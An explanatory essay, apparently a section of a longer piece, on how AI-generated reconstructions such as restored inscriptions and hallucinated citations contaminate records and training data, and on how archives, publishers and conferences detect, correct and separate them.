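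Keeping the alternatives works better. If each of the ten stones counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B, the totals are 80 and 20, and B is back at 20%. Ignoring the ten stones also gives 20%, so the alternatives add no information about how common B is. But they let the developer keep the rest of the inscription in the training data without teaching the model that the restored word was certain.

Ithaca already learns dates from labels that spread the probability over several decades. Its developers could in principle have done the same for disputed letters, but most editions print only one restoration, and few indicate how likely it is.

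Developers can also change the weighting of the data during training. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland supplemented real Greek with 676,000 passages that a model had translated from Latin. Towards the end of training, they gradually reduced the share of this artificial Greek, then the share of text that simple rules had labelled, and finished with only their best data. This gave better results than an abrupt switch. Imperfect text can thus be useful early in training if the model finishes on more reliable text, although this experiment measured how well the model predicted Greek in general, not whether it retained particular errors.

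### Tests on untouched sources

These methods are of little use if the test data contains the same errors as the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested their models only on intact passages because an expert's restoration may not match what the notary wrote. Their Bologna documents had also never been public, so no existing language model could have been trained on them.

McGovern and colleagues compared Apollo Restore's suggestions with editors' restorations, which they called a "silver label", and reported agreement rather than accuracy. The distinction matters to anyone who reuses the figures, because a rival that matches editors less often may have made better suggestions.

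Keeping a test text out of the training data is hard because the same Greek work can exist in a dozen scanned editions under different titles, and later authors quote it. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland grouped editions of the same work and removed sentences that overlapped with the test texts, including reordered copies and matching runs of five words. Even then, they promise only that a model was not trained on the passage itself.

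For scans, the equivalent is a set of raw measurements, and researchers have built public collections of these. For recordings, it is audio that people transcribed without seeing a machine's transcript. Such tests take more work than reusing an existing database, because somebody has to get the raw data from the scanner or listen to the tape.

An overall score on clean sources may not reveal the drift towards common readings. If a model stops producing B altogether, it will be right on all the As and lose at most 20 points. If B is one reading in a thousand, it will lose only a tenth of a point. A developer who wants to know whether rare names or diseases are disappearing has to test them separately, with enough examples of each. The best source of new examples is evidence that no earlier model or editor has filled in, such as a newly excavated stone.

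## Can a contaminated record be cleaned?

People can clean a contaminated record only if something survives to check it against, and even then the correction rarely reaches everything built on the error. In the gravestone example, someone would have to discover that a model supplied the letters "Dio" and change the entry from "Diodoros" back to "---doros". The historian's count of Isis names and the model trained on the database would still need separate corrections.

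### Finding the reconstruction

Invented citations are the easiest reconstructions to find, because large indexes list most of the real works that people cite. Zhao and colleagues point out that no comparable index exists for factual claims in clinical notes. A reader has to check a note against the recording, or a fast scan against another scan. If the source is gone, the reader can only judge whether the content looks genuine.

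The *TimeCapsule* test of Victorian prose suggests that judgement can be unreliable. The test included only ten genuine passages, and each of the two experts rejected four or five of them. One dismissed a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected a passage by Charles Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s, although Victorians used it.

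Even a much lower false-positive rate would be a problem in a real archive, where most documents are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are machine-made. The better of the two readers, who spotted every generated passage, might find all 100 but would also reject 4,000 to 5,000 genuine ones.

Citation checkers can have the same problem. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 faulty ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in 10,000 references in PubMed Central are invented. For every 10,000 references there, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag about 26 invented ones and 5,000 real ones. The test references came from only three documents, so the tools may do better elsewhere.

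A checker that searches several sources before flagging a citation raises fewer false alarms, but its flags still take a lot of work to verify. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran 2.2 million citations from computer science papers through such a checker, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid.

Their checker, like Zhao and colleagues' method, compares only titles, so it can accept a reference that attaches invented details to a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found 17 such references, all with at least some made-up authors. Many of the hallucinated references in the study took more manual checking than anyone could expect of a reviewer.

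### When the index already lists the invented work

A checker can also miss an invented work that is already in the index it searches. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four databases. One of the four was Google Scholar, so the audit could have passed an invented work that other papers had already cited. Zhao and colleagues' audit had the same weakness.

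Delay makes an invented work harder to detect. A checker may catch the first paper that cites it but pass the fifth, because the first four have left a record of the work. Xu and colleagues' checker also saves its results and reuses them when the same title comes up again, so one wrong acceptance could clear every later paper that cites the work.

A stricter rule would accept an entry only if it led to the work itself, a publisher's page or a library copy. This would flag some real books and reports that nobody has put online, so a person would have to check those. Sometimes the reference itself contains a clue. *The mystery of the phantom reference* tells how a reader grew suspicious of Elsevier's made-up sample article partly because its journal had supposedly reached volume 163. Journals in that field usually publish one volume a year, and the only real journal with a similar name started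 in 2002.

### Correcting the entry

Publishers had corrected or retracted very few of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers at the time of the audit in February 2026. They had acted on about 45. Many of the others were recent, so their publishers may not yet have known about the fake citations.

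Editors also disagree about what to do when they find a hallucinated reference. In a commentary on the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argued for retracting any paper that contains one. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when a paper has only one or two and they are incidental to the findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. David Resnik, a research ethicist, also thinks the response should depend on what the reference supports. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have argued that invented references can amount to fabricated data in a review article, where the cited works are the evidence.

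The disagreement is partly about whether one invented reference discredits the rest of a paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, thinks it does. When authors have clearly not checked a model's output, Dietterich wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media, "we can't trust anything in the paper". *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) raises the same question about at least 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Dietterich's inference is reasonable grounds for checking a paper closely but weaker grounds for retracting it, because some authors use a model only to format their reference lists and don't notice that it has changed them.

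Conferences and preprint servers have mostly acted on new papers:

- For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for manual checks, Naddaf and Quill report. According to ICLR (2026), at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. Some of the false alarms were real works whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.
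- In 2026 ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. It removed the papers before publication, and the authors have to resubmit them through the normal process.
- In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) in July that some authors must then have their work peer-reviewed before arXiv will take it, typically for three submissions.

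Publishers' rules vary more. In April 2026, Naddaf and Quill reported that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated citations, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may let authors revise if the errors don't affect the conclusions. One Taylor & Francis journal, the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references.

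Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support arXiv's ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. Penalties could also make cleaning harder, because an author who discovers an invented reference in an old paper has less reason to report it if doing so could lead to a ban. A journal that wants its past papers corrected might do better to promise leniency to authors who come forward.

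### How far a correction travels

Retracted papers give the best evidence of what happens after a correction, because journals publish retraction notices and indexes display them. Retraction reduces citations but does not stop them. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an estimate that retracted papers receive about 60% fewer citations than comparable papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took a random sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 53% received at least one citation a year or more after the retraction, although the index Gracia used labels nearly all 397 as retracted.

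Some of these citations are harmless. An author may cite a paper to discuss its retraction, and a paper retracted for plagiarism may contain correct results. But authors rarely mention the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a study of PubMed Central in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction.

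Corrections work best for errors that many people already know about. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that retraction generally reduced citations by a larger share for highly cited papers than for less-cited ones. This suggests that correcting a wrongly restored name in a regional database would be less effective, because few people would hear about the correction.

Corrections also fail to reach the data used to train models. The European Union publishes formal corrections to its laws. One raised the minimum period for keeping certain records from one year to two in the French version of a directive. Gracia looked for 2,082 such corrections in a public legal dataset, and 95.5% of the passages still had the original error.

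Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions about seriously wrong passages. Of the answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the uncorrected one. When the models were given both versions side by side, they picked the right one 53% of the time, little better than chance. But when each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. Another AI model judged the answers, and Gracia could not show that the models' errors came from the dataset. Still, the labelling result suggests that a correction should include both the old wording and the new, so that a reader or model that finds the old version can tell it no longer applies.

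### Correcting what people built on the error

A complete clean-up would trace every work that relied on an error, then correct or withdraw each one. This has been easiest when institutions caught the error early. ACL removed its papers before they appeared in the proceedings, so there was little later work to trace. In the Georgia divorce case, the appeals court cancelled the order that relied on two invented cases, and few other decisions are likely to have depended on that order because it concerned one couple's divorce. The New Jersey judge's opinion, however, had already been cited in another lawsuit before it was withdrawn. The ACL and Georgia examples don't show that an institution can trace an AI-made error through years of later work.

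Tracing must also cover works that cite the error indirectly. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites research in which retracted papers did more harm to these works than to those that cited them directly, possibly because people who take a claim from a second paper never look up the retracted one and so never see the retraction notice.

When a paper is wrong, a citation index at least lists the later papers to check. Nothing similar exists for a name copied from one database to another. Correcting the name Diodoros in the island's database would not change the historian's published count unless someone remembered which stones it included. The developer of the new model would have to retrain it, and someone would have to check every restoration already accepted from it.

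### Keeping observations and reconstructions apart

Because tracing is so difficult, it is cheaper to store records in a way that makes mistakes reversible. For the inscriptions, this could work in four steps:

1. One file holds what people read on each stone, such as "---doros", with a photograph. Nobody overwrites it with a guess.
2. A separate file holds the proposed restorations, each with its model, version and date.
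3. The website combines the two files when a reader opens an entry.
4. If a model proves unreliable, an editor deletes its proposals, and the affected entries show gaps again.

In the collection of 100 stones, 60 were intact, and 48 of those read A. A model filled the gaps in the other 40 with A, raising the number of stones reading A to 88. With the original and reconstructed text in separate files, an editor could remove all 40 reconstructions in a minute. If the database had stored only the combined text, someone would have to re-examine all 88 stones to find them.

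Separate files also let an archive replace old reconstructions when a better model appears. A hospital that kept the raw measurements from two brain scans could reconstruct both with the same software, which would remove some of the false change caused by differing software. But a historian who quotes a restoration in 2026 needs to be able to find it in 2030, so the archive must also keep dated copies of what it used to display. An editor would also have to review the new restorations, which costs more than the computing.

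The first file can also contain misreadings, as Stroud's edition of Draco's law perhaps did, which is why the photograph matters.

A similar separation already works for citations. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that they almost never invent a work. The tools retrieve real records and check each citation with ordinary code instead of the language model. They can still repeat an error in the index or cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

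### What it costs to keep the source

Keeping the raw data from scans takes a lot of space, though perhaps less than hospitals fear. At 800 megabytes per scan, a hospital that made 100 such scans a day, 250 days a year, would collect about 20 terabytes a year, compared with 0.15 terabytes of finished images. A single large hard drive can hold 20 terabytes, but backups, security and software that can still read a manufacturer's format ten years later cost more than the drive. A hospital could reduce these expenses by keeping raw data only from fast scans and only until the patient's next examination.

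A ten-minute recording of a consultation takes up two to three megabytes at a quality good enough for speech, so storing it costs little. Privacy is a much better reason to delete it, because nobody can undo a leak. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

A clinic could keep only short clips of the passages where the recogniser had low confidence. That would protect privacy better than keeping the whole recording, but Kuhn and colleagues found that low-confidence flags miss many of the errors. A better compromise is to keep the whole recording until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note, then delete it. Whatever the clinic decides, the note should include "answer about allergies inaudible" where that is true. This takes almost no effort, and readers can still see the gap after the recording is gone.

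### Copies from before generative AI

Libraries and index providers can also keep dated copies of their records from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If a 2021 copy of a good index doesn't list an article supposedly published in 2015 but today's version does, someone should check whether the entry came from another paper's reference list. The test is useless for works supposedly published after the copy was made, and it will sometimes cast doubt on a real article that the index added late.

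Old copies contain many errors of their own. Elsevier's sample article and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" were both circulating before ChatGPT. The *TimeCapsule* model was trained on Victorian books scanned by the Internet Archive, and the stray asterisks in its output are probably scanning noise or footnote marks. A 2018 copy of Greek inscriptions would predate Ithaca's restorations but still include Köhler's from 1867.

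A frozen copy also misses every later correction. The legal dataset that Gracia tested, for example, held EU laws as first published and apparently none of the corrections. An archive that keeps an old copy should therefore leave it unchanged and show a dated list of corrections beside it.
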